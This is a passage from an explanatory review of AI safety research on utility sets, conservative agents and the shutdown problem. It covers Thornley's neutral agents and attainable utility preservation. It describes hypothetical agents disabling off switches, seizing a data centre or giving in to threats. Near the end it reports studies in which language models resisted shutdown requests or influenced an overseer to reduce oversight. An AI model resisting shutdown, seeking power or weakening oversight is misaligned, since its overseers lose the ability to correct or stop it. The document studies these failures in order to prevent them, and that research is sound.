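That function is harder to write than to describe. If it scores only whether the button works, the agent could lock the door to the room. If it scores whether she approves of the agent's plans, the agent could raise the score by manipulating her. If it scores the exact probability that she can intervene, almost any useful plan might fail, since even sending her on holiday could lower that probability slightly. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over other goals, so the agent doesn't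 have to weigh shutdown against them.

The veto protects only the human's ability to intervene. It doesn't give the agent a reason to tell her when intervention is needed, and she may not recognize a dangerous plan in time.

### Handing control to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that asks for help under a separate rule, so asking doesn't have to win a unanimous vote. The agent asks a *mentor*, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. It represents its uncertainty about how the world works and which rewards it will receive with a set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards. It applies the worst-case rule to these models instead of requiring unanimity among utility functions.

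At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 percent.
2. It finds the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. This lowest reward is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
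4. It lets the mentor choose the next action if the mentor's value exceeds the pessimistic value by a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

The agent is therefore more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious plan. It can ask even if asking is not worthwhile under some of its models.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it asks falls to zero. This looks like fully updated deference, but some of the agent's caution remains. Let *E* be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own action is at least

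1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and *c* measures how plausible it initially finds a certain pessimistic alternative compared with the true model. The guarantee covers events that the designers never thought of, provided they are simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

The pessimistic alternative matches the true world exactly until *E* happens, and then predicts zero reward forever, so no evidence before then can favour one model over the other. If β is high enough, the pessimistic model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that would cause *E* has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or hands control to the mentor.

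The required level of pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, β must be at least 99.995 percent to guarantee a 95 percent chance of avoiding *E*. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first to raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. Their proof assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers and that the mentor can be trusted not to cause *E*. They offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

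A designer could apply the same idea to a utility set by including a function that matches the human's on every familiar outcome but gives a terrible score to an unfamiliar one. The human's choices among familiar outcomes could never show that this function was wrong, so it would keep its veto however much the agent learned about her. It would block unprecedented benefits as well as unprecedented disasters, so the agent would need a rule like Cohen and Hutter's to bring in a human who could approve the benefits.

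## What unanimous approval guarantees, and what it does not

A harmful change can get unanimous approval if all the utility functions in the set are wrong about the same thing. A theorem gives the exact condition under which this can't happen, assuming the agent's forecasts are right.

### The coverage theorem

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the set contains the functions *u*₁ to *u*ₖ. Let *v* be the correct utility function, the one people would judge the results by if they could write it down. The set *approves* a change from lottery *p* to lottery *q* if E_q(*u*ᵢ) ≥ E_p(*u*ᵢ) for every *i*. Every approved change is at least as good by *v* if and only if

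*v* = *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ + *c*,

where *c* is a constant and none of the weights *w*ᵢ is negative. When this holds, the set *covers* *v*.

One direction takes a line of algebra. If *v* has this form, the constant cancels and

E_q(*v*) − E_p(*v*) = Σ *w*ᵢ [E_q(*u*ᵢ) − E_p(*u*ᵢ)].

Approval means that no bracket is negative, so the sum isn't negative either.

For the other direction, suppose *v* does not have this form. We can treat each function as a point with one coordinate per outcome. The functions that the set covers form a closed convex cone, and *v* lies outside it, so a flat boundary separates the two, as in the earlier proof about approved shifts. This gives a number *d*(*x*) for each outcome *x* such that Σ *d*(*x*)*f*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every covered function *f*, while Σ *d*(*x*)*v*(*x*) < 0. The set covers every constant, positive or negative, so the numbers *d*(*x*) sum to zero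 and describe a shift of probability between outcomes. If we scale this shift down and apply it to a lottery that gives every outcome some chance, we get a change that the set approves but that is worse by *v*.

The inertia rule also requires at least one function to score strictly higher. This makes no difference unless the functions conflict so completely that the agent never acts. Otherwise, we can meet the requirement by mixing a little of some strictly better change into the harmful one, and *v* still falls.

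The theorem is a form of one that John Harsanyi published in 1955 about people and society. As Danan and colleagues state it, if each person's preferences and society's preferences fit expected utility theory, society respects every unanimous preference exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant. Here the functions in the set replace the people, and *v* replaces society. Harsanyi's theorem is often read as an argument for utilitarianism, but an AI designer can use it without choosing any weights, because she only needs some suitable weights to exist.

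A unanimously approved change can do harm if some weights are negative, which is possible when society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is. For example, an agent whose set includes a function for hours of video watched would approve any change that raised those hours without affecting its other scores. Every such change does harm if *v* gives watching time a negative weight.

Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to people and societies with incomplete preferences. In the version relevant here, the correct goal is itself a set of utility functions, and the agent's set has to cover each of them. If the correct goal contains two functions and the agent's set covers only the first, the agent may approve a change that is better on the first and worse on the second, which people with that goal would leave unranked.

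### Unknown weights

The theorem doesn't require anyone to know the weights, which is unanimity's main advantage over maximizing a single function. In another model, Cross and colleagues consider an agent that cares about every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. On the frontier, no attribute can rise without another falling. If people value even one point on the frontier very little, some agent of this kind will drive the world to that point as its power grows.

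Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. If it trades these off wrongly, it buys the cheapest ingredients to serve more meals and gives up customer satisfaction completely.

Suppose people value 2*a* + *b* and the agent maximizes *a* + 2*b*. Moving from 5 units of each attribute to 1 unit of *a* and 10 of *b* raises the agent's score from 15 to 21 but lowers the human score from 15 to 12. An agent that uses *a* and *b* as two separate utility functions rejects this move because *a* falls. Any change that lowers neither *a* nor *b* also can't lower either formula, or any other weighted sum of *a* and *b* with nonnegative weights.

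But listing the right attributes isn't always enough. Suppose the correct function is √*a* + √*b*, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The status quo has 4 units of each attribute and scores 4. A gamble gives an equal chance of 9 units of each or none of either. The expected amount of each rises to 4.5, so the set approves the gamble, but its expected score on the correct function is 3. Neither *a* nor *b* reflects people's dislike of the risk, so no weighted sum of them can. Using √*a* and √*b* as the two functions would fix this case.

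### Missing values

Coverage fails more badly when the set leaves a value out. Suppose an office assistant's set has one function for speed and one for cost, but none for privacy. A change that improves speed by 1 and cost by 1 but worsens privacy by 10 passes unanimously, even though its total score is −8 if all three values count equally. The assistant could approve ten such changes, and no function in the set would measure the 100 units of lost privacy.

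Designers often leave values out because those values are hard to measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores standing in for education and step counts for health.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a single maximizer with this problem. The maximizer's score depends on only some of the attributes people value, and resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The paper proves that if the maximizer settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the score ends up at its minimum. In one example, a system that recommends content maximizes advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first and then falls.

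Unanimity stops an agent from sacrificing one listed attribute for another, but the agent can still improve all the listed ones at the expense of the omitted ones. How much harm this can do depends on how much of *v* the set misses. Write

*v* = *w*₁*u*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ + *c* + *r*,

where *r* is the part left over. An approved change can lower the expected value of *v* by at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of *r*. If the forecasts stay fixed, the same limit applies to a whole series of approved changes, since every *u*ᵢ ends at least as high as it started. This is reassuring if the set misses only a small detail. In the office example, *r* is privacy itself, and the limit is everything people have to lose there.

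Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider several remedies. If the agent leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, and its score otherwise matches human utility, then raising its score also raises human utility. But it is hard to tell an agent to preserve things that nobody has listed. A designer who plans for the worst case should switch the agent off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on a listed one.

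A better result is possible if we assume that the agent wastes nothing, so it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as its gains elsewhere require. People can then list the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the agent make small improvements, and revise the list as conditions change, but this works only while they can still revise it.

### Why every function might approve of power

Money, computing power and control help with almost any goal. If the office assistant could take over a data centre without permission, the extra computing power would make its work faster and cheaper. The takeover would therefore raise the score on both functions and be approved unanimously. People would lose control of the data centre, but neither function measures that loss.

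The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such resources because they are useful for so many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this treats several different claims as one. Power may be useful to an agent that won't pursue it, and an agent that pursues some power may not want enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

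Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and co-authors, which shows that most reward functions favour keeping options open. For example, a patient agent might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a room with two states, where it can stay in whichever it prefers. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, four put the highest reward in the room and two put it on shutdown.

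Thorstad replies that if we replaced shutdown with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, the same reasoning would imply that most agents would go there and stay. Either that is an easy fix, or counting reward functions gives little evidence about what real agents will do.

For a utility set, it isn't enough that most functions favour the room. If ten functions each independently had a two-thirds chance of favouring it, all ten would do so less than 2 percent of the time. Even then, a single plan for using the room would have to beat shutdown on every function. Suppose one function scores the room's two states 3 and 1, another scores them 1 and 3, and both score shutdown 2. Each function gives its highest score to a state in the room, but neither state beats shutdown on both functions. Splitting the time equally between the states averages 2 on each function,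 which only ties with shutdown.

But designers don't choose functions at random. A useful agent's functions will probably all reward finishing its work, and computing power is easy to share between goals. If the data centre provides 10 units of computing and the agent uses 5 to increase speed and 5 to reduce cost, both scores rise.

Utility functions learned from people's judgements might also treat means as ends, because people approve of earning money even when they want it only for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small confusion of this kind can have a large effect. In its example, an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal, and a mistaken reward function gives that state one-twentieth of the goal's reward. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn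 the goal's reward again, so it earns more on average by staying in the intermediate state forever. In a utility set, one function without this confusion could veto that plan if it scored the plan below the status quo.

The coverage theorem also applies to power. If the set covers the correct function and the forecasts are right, any takeover the agent approves is at least as good for people as leaving things alone. The objection is therefore that the set may be missing a value, in this case human control. This omission is especially likely to cause trouble because human control tends to fall as the agent's power grows, while an arbitrary omitted value might rise or fall as the agent works.

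### Adding a function for human control

A designer could add a function that scores how much control people keep. If *v* is a weighted sum of speed, cost and control, the larger set covers it, and the agent leaves the data centre alone.

The designer then has to define control. The earlier discussion of a permanent veto showed that scoring whether the button works or whether the human approves leaves loopholes. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a proposal to reward an agent for a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much someone's actions can influence what happens next. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) notes that the usual definition comes from information theory and objects that it depends too much on how the possible actions are encoded.

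Empowerment also does not account for which kinds of influence matter. In the simplest case, a person's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results she can bring about. An off switch gives her two possible results, or 1 bit. A panel that can turn on any one of 1,000 coloured lights gives her about 10 bits. An agent that replaced the switch with the panel would therefore increase her empowerment.

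*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, an essay from an online forum, argues that no purely formal definition can solve this kind of problem. In its example, an AI can either turn on a yellow light or start a nuclear war. Under a utility function that treats a yellow light as an unthinkable disaster, starting the war is the low-impact choice. To rule this out, someone has to decide which features of the world count.

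According to the essay, this choice is harder than the rest of the problem but easier than writing down all of human values. People who disagree about politics and morality mostly agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly and can ignore air currents in the room.

A control function must also take account of what people say. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people want the agent off if they have said "shut down" and on if they have said the opposite. They consider this simple to state but hard to learn from preference data. A function that always rewarded either being switched off or staying on would get one of the two cases wrong.

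### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues also use many utility functions to make an agent cautious, but in a different way. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent one main reward and a list of auxiliary ones. For each auxiliary reward, the agent estimates how well it could do if it pursued that reward from then on, both after a proposed action and after doing nothing for a step. It then maximizes

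task reward − λ × (sum of the changes in attainable reward) / (total attainable after doing nothing),

where each change counts as positive whether the agent's ability rises or falls, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, and the agent could earn 10 on each after doing nothing, or 15 on each after taking over the data centre. The changes add up to 15. Dividing by the original total of 30 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.34. The agent still takes over the data centre if doing so adds 1 to its task reward, but not if it adds 0.2. The takeover passes a unanimity test over speed and cost in both cases, though a large task reward can outweigh this penalty but not a veto under unanimity.

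The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random for each trial, and even five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that breaking things or losing options changes an agent's ability to pursue most goals, including the correct one. Thirty random functions would be useless as a utility set, because they would almost never unanimously approve a change.

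They tested the method in 2019 in five small grid worlds, each designed to reveal one kind of mistake. The table compares it with an ordinary learner and three variants. One penalizes only losses of ability, another compares abilities with those in the starting state, and the last compares them with a world in which the agent never acted.

| Mistake to avoid | Full method | Losses only | Starting state | Never acted | Ordinary learner |
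|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Disabling the off switch | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back to break | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch result matters most for unanimity. An agent about to be shut down can do more if it disables the switch, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from doing so. A veto has the same weakness because it applies only when a score falls.

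The full method also had to look several steps ahead. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch, because after doing nothing for one step it could still disable the switch on the next. In a simplified calculation using the discount rate from the experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when the method looks one step ahead and 250 when it looks several steps ahead.

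These worlds were tiny, but *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds. *Be Considerate* points out that the method protects the agent's own abilities, not other people's. A robot that can climb over boxes loses little by stacking them in a corridor, even if a person in a wheelchair can no longer get through. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents, using scores from weaker overseers as the auxiliary functions and adjusting λ after each action.

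### Bad defaults and threats

The coverage theorem compares an approved change only with the status quo, so it guarantees little when the status quo is bad. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off in the middle of a task. The status quo is then shutdown, which scores 0 on both of the agent's utility functions, while disabling the switch and finishing the task scores 3 and 2. Disabling the switch therefore gets unanimous approval. If the people had a good reason to stop the agent, neither utility function accounts for it.

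Someone else can also worsen the default on purpose. Suppose handing over customer records scores −2 on one function and −3 on the other, while refusing scores 0 on both, so the agent refuses. An attacker then credibly threatens to wipe the company's servers, which would score −5 on both functions, unless the agent hands over the records. Handing them over is now better than the default on both functions, so the agent does it. The theorem still holds, because losing the records is better than losing the servers. But the outcome is worse on both functions than before the threat, and an agent known to give in will attract more threats.

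A designer could define the status quo as what would have happened without the threat. The agent would then refuse to hand over the records, even though it might lose the servers. It would also need to distinguish threats from ordinary dangers, because if a fire were about to destroy the servers, it should accept a smaller loss to save them.

The agent has less scope to manipulate the default. If it tried to damage the servers to make a forbidden option look better, the damage would lower its scores first, and the veto would block the attempt. This protection fails if the damage affects a value the set leaves out, or if the agent doesn't foresee the damage.

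### Wrong forecasts

An agent can approve a harmful plan if its forecasts are wrong, even when its set of utility functions covers the correct one. Suppose a plan scores 2 on every function if it works and −10 if it fails. An agent that gives it a 95 percent chance of working expects 1.4 on every function and goes ahead. If the real chance is 50 percent, the expected score is −4. Adding more utility functions with the same scores would not change the decision, because the agent would apply the same forecast to all of them.

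Pairing every function with several probability distributions restores the guarantee if the set covers *v* and the correct probabilities are a weighted average of those distributions. The expected gain on *v* is then a weighted sum of the expected gains on all the pairs, with no negative weights. In the example, adding a distribution that gives the plan a 50 percent chance of success would block it, whether or not the 95 percent forecast was right.

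### The cost of covering more

Adding functions makes a set more likely to cover the correct one but makes unanimous approval rarer. A set of all possible utility functions is certain to cover the correct one, but no change can win its unanimous approval, because for every function that scores a change as an improvement, its negative scores the change as a loss. In the discussion under *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, one commenter describes a similar dilemma, in which methods that limit an AI's impact either fail to prevent catastrophes or never do anything useful.

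The commenter is more hopeful about methods that don't have to work for every conceivable function. The commenter suggests that an AI that had learned to describe the world in natural terms probably wouldn't treat an extreme aversion to yellow lights as a reasonable goal. Learning those terms may remove many absurd functions from the set, but it doesn't decide between the reasonable ones.

A designer who knows something about how to weight people's utilities can leave fewer options unranked. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) describes a society that requires unanimity over a range of possible weightings. A wider range leaves more options unranked, and if the range includes every weighting, any one person can block a change.

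Suppose speed, cost and privacy are on a common scale, and the designer is sure that each deserves at least 20 percent of the weight. Then no value can have more than 60 percent, and the designer needs to check only three utility functions, each giving 60 percent to one value and 20 percent to each of the other two.

| Change in speed, cost and privacy | 60% on speed | 60% on cost | 60% on privacy | Approved? |
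|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +5, −1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| +1, +1, −10 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −5.6 | No |

With a separate function for each value, the agent would have to refuse both changes because each lowers privacy. The narrower set allows the first and still blocks the second, but it requires the designer to put the values on a common scale and be right about the range of weights. If privacy deserved 90 percent of the weight and the other two values 5 percent each, the first change would score −0.4, but the agent would still approve it.

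## Agents with no preference about being shut down

All the utility functions in a set can favor disabling an off switch, as they did for the agent that people were about to stop mid-task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses incomplete preferences differently. His agent has no status quo or veto, and is designed to have no preference about when it shuts down.

### The shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* describes a hypothetical agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, never try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley's theorem implies that these requirements conflict for an agent with complete preferences. If the agent has a preference about whether the button is pressed, it will try to cause or prevent a press to get the outcome it prefers. An agent that ranks enough outcomes to be useful will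 usually have such a preference.

A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Suppose an agent earns money for its user, and a short trajectory that earns $1 is exactly as good to it as a long one that earns $2. The short trajectory must then be worse than a long one that earns $3 and better than a long one that earns $1. Only one amount can make a long trajectory exactly as good as the short one, and every other amount gives the agent a reason to delay shutdown or bring it forward. An agent that wants to shut down is also a problem, because it might misbehave so that people press the shutdown button.

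In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much this shows about real danger. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind having interfered with the button if everything else turns out the same, but an agent that cared about people's wishes would mind. It might also treat a request to stop as evidence that carrying on would do harm, as the robot does in the off-switch game. Thornley's proposal is meant as a safeguard in case agents fail to learn to care about such things.

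### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The theorem needs completeness, so Thornley drops it. His agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. With two short and two long trajectories, the pairs look like this:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Short with $1, short with $2 | Prefers $2 |
| Long with $1, long with $5 | Prefers $5 |
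| Short with $1, long with $1 | Unranked |
| Short with $1, long with $5 | Unranked |
| Short with $2, long with $1 | Unranked |
| Short with $2, long with $5 | Unranked |

In the dessert example, adding enough cream made the pie better than the sorbet. Here, no improvement is large enough to make one option better than the other, so the last pair would stay unranked even if the $5 were raised to $5 million.

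Two utility functions can reproduce the table. Both count dollars, but one adds 10 points to every short trajectory and the other adds 10 to every long one. They rank trajectories of the same length identically, but rank any two of different lengths in opposite orders. The bonus has to be larger than any possible difference in earnings, so it would need to be much larger for an agent that might earn $5 million.

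### Random choice instead of a default

Under the inertia rule, an agent that starts with the short trajectory and $2 keeps it when offered the long one with $5, and an agent that starts with the long one keeps the long one. The agent in Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, picks at random instead. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. He avoids defaults because some sets of options have no obvious status quo. A trainer can also observe and reward random choice.

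This seems to imply that the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that outside training, no action guarantees a trajectory of a particular length. Resisting might give a 99 percent chance of a long trajectory and allowing shutdown a 1 percent chance, but both lengths are possible either way. He calls such options *same-length lotteries*, and the agent can have preferences between them. He argues that a competent agent should always see its options this way, because if it gave some length a probability of zero, no evidence could change its mind.

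### From random choice to ignoring the odds

Thornley's argument that the agent will allow shutdown has three steps:

1. *Preferences only between same-length lotteries.* This follows from the condition on trajectories together with Negative Dominance, which the section on refused gains introduced, a ban on preference cycles, and a condition called Non-Arbitrariness.
2. *Neutrality.* The agent never pays to shift probability between trajectory lengths. This needs the further condition that an agent with no preference between several lotteries won't pay to make some of them likelier. Someone happy to let a wheel pick their ice cream wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel.
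3. *Allowing shutdown.* This needs *Maximality*, under which the agent rejects any option when it prefers another available one and picks at random among the rest. It also needs resistance to cost something, such as time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
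|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing it, separately for early and late shutdown, and allows it because that is better in both cases.

The two functions with bonuses of 10 don't give this result. The function that favours short trajectories scores allowing shutdown at 10.2 and resisting at 2.8, while the one that favours long trajectories scores them at 2.2 and 10.8. Unanimity leaves the two actions unranked, so under the inertia rule the agent allows shutdown only if that is the default. No other utility set can reproduce all of a neutral agent's preferences either, because those preferences violate independence, which utility sets satisfy. Thornley gives up independence but keeps Negative Dominance, which utility sets give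 up.

Neutrality alone doesn't make an agent useful. Suppose it can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first plan is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so Neutrality doesn't decide between them. Thornley adds four conditions:

- Among lotteries over trajectories of one length, the agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each length *l* has its own utility function *u*ₗ.
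- The *Ramsey Yardstick* puts these functions on a common scale, using pairs of mixed lotteries that the agent finds equally good. Trainers can choose those pairs.
- The agent's preferences over all lotteries are transitive.
- A weak form of independence applies to lotteries the agent finds equally good.

Together with Neutrality, these imply *Neutrality+*. For same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

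Σ *u*ₗ(*X* given length *l*) > Σ *u*ₗ(*Y* given length *l*).

The probabilities of the lengths no longer affect the score. In the example, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, even though it may know that it can.

### What a neutral agent might still do

A neutral agent takes foolish risks, as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change their chance of dying. Suppose working earns the agent $1 and leaves a 99 percent chance that it avoids early shutdown and earns another $100. Stealing earns $2 but cuts that chance to 1 percent. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But the agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people could still shut the agent down and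 retrain it to care about theft. This helps only if they can recover from the first theft.

A neutral agent can also resist shutdown if it takes survival as a sign of its own power. If the paperclip agent expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 when it resists and survives, resisting is better in the late case. Thornley expects such an agent to make only a feeble attempt, because surviving after a feeble attempt is even stronger evidence of power, and feeble attempts rarely succeed.

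Another difficulty arises when the agent can commit itself before it receives news. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot that will protect it from shutdown only if a profitable opportunity turns up. The robot raises the agent's average earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 if shutdown comes late and leaves them at $2 if it comes early, so the agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. If the agent valued both cases on the same scale, it would build any robot that cost less than about 42 cents. The safeguard therefore depends on people keeping such commitments expensive.

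### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward function for this purpose. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times in a row without remembering earlier rounds. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

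λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *n* is how often the agent has already chosen this trajectory length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect at this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two trajectory lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the multiplier is 0.81 for another long trajectory and about 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't remember what it chose. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose both lengths equally often and collect as much as possible at each.

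They trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, each for 131,072 rounds. They measured neutrality in bits, so an agent that picks each of two lengths half the time scores 1 and an agent that always picks the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. The new reward raised average neutrality from 0.199 to 0.995 and lowered usefulness from 0.936 to 0.900.

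These agents learned a separate policy for each grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new ones.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new | 0.742 | 0.747 |
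| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The neutral agents were less useful than the others on the training grids but more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept these agents from overfitting, that is, from learning quirks of the training grids that don't carry over.

But this measure of usefulness does not count coins that the agent could have reached by running for longer. In one grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time or press the button and collect one worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent averages 3 and scores 1.0 for usefulness, while an ordinary agent collects 4. Thorstad calls this a high *safety tax* and points out that the loss grows without limit as the later coin's value increases. Thornley expects agents that are uncertain how long they will run to follow Neutrality+ instead of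 choosing at random, which would let them invest for the long term. They would still give up gains that depend on making a long trajectory more likely, because the proposal removes their motive to do so.

### Tests on language models

A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered two short trajectories and two long ones, with one better than the other at each length. Before training, Qwen gave the long trajectories a probability of 0.995 and Llama gave them 0.789. After training, the probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502 on new tasks, and both models almost never chose the worse options.

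The more important test used 500 prompts in which the length was uncertain and the model could choose to make a later shutdown more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, as in the paperclip example.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
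| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

The training prompts had involved only lengths known with certainty, so this result is some evidence for the step from trajectories to lotteries. It is still far from full Neutrality, which requires a probability of zero. The two models also differed on control prompts in which delaying shutdown improved the score at every length. Qwen favoured the delay, as a neutral agent should, but Llama remained reluctant, so it may have learned something closer to a general habit of leaving shutdown alone.

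In an earlier test by Cullen and colleagues, a smaller Llama model had the option of influencing a human overseer to reduce oversight. It did so on 91 of 100 prompts after ordinary training and on 47 after training with the new reward. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because choosing at random between the two options would give about the same result.

None of these tests let a model build other agents. In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one participant concedes that same-length preferences don't guarantee that an agent won't do this, since building helpers may improve its score at every length. Thornley argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was building.

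In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models that had not had this training. They inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and gave the models a way to check each request's signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model on a single set, 11.7 percent. Without the signature check, its rate on the same tasks was 47.5 percent.

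Many failures occurred because models doubted that the request was genuine or wanted to finish a nearly complete task, and had little to do with wanting to stay on. Neutrality about being shut down wouldn't remove doubts about the request. In the developers' sessions, though, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature.

The wording of a request also affects whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on 13 models, in which the three most capable kept working through an announced shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared.

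### Do the gaps survive in behaviour?

John Wentworth accepts that the behaviour people want around a shutdown button reveals incomplete preferences. But the contract argument he made with David Lorell implies that such preferences won't stay incomplete, because an agent that gains by committing itself in advance will come to act as though it had a complete ranking. If preferences are just patterns of behaviour, the agent's preferences are then complete.

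Part of Thornley's reply is about definitions. Wentworth and Lorell say an agent lacks a preference between two options when it keeps whichever one it has, and the contract improves on those refusals to switch. Thornley's agent doesn't favour what it has, and his earlier point about judging whole plans applies to it too.

He also accepts much of the conclusion. Under Neutrality+, the agent's preferences are complete over same-length lotteries, which he thinks are the only options it will face after training. The gaps in its preferences appear during training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the probability of each length. An observer would see a complete ranking, but it would not match an expected-utility maximizer's, because a maximizer would take those probabilities into account.

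A neutral agent might even sign such a contract. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of starting with a short trajectory and $1, and a 40 percent chance of starting with a long trajectory and $5. The contract commits it to swap the first for the long trajectory and $5, and the second for the short trajectory and $2. Signing raises the short trajectory's payoff from $1 to $2 and leaves the long one's at $5, so the agent signs. The chance of a long trajectory rises from 40 to 60 percent, although the agent gave up nothing to raise it. Contracts can therefore change how long a neutral agent runs without giving it a preference about length.

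A neutral agent may instead face pressure to rewrite its preferences because they violate independence, and Thornley acknowledges that money pumps can exploit such violations. He expects rewriting to take significant resources, and expects a neutral agent to do it in the way that uses the fewest, which people would probably notice.

### Strict priority for shutdown instructions

Benavoli and colleagues give the robot a ranking in which obeying a shutdown instruction comes before every task. They first assume that a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so the robot's utility is the sum of a task score and a shutdown score. If being off is always worth 10 points, the robot resists shutdown when its remaining work is worth more than 10 and seeks shutdown when the work is worth less. The shutdown score must therefore depend on the person's instructions.

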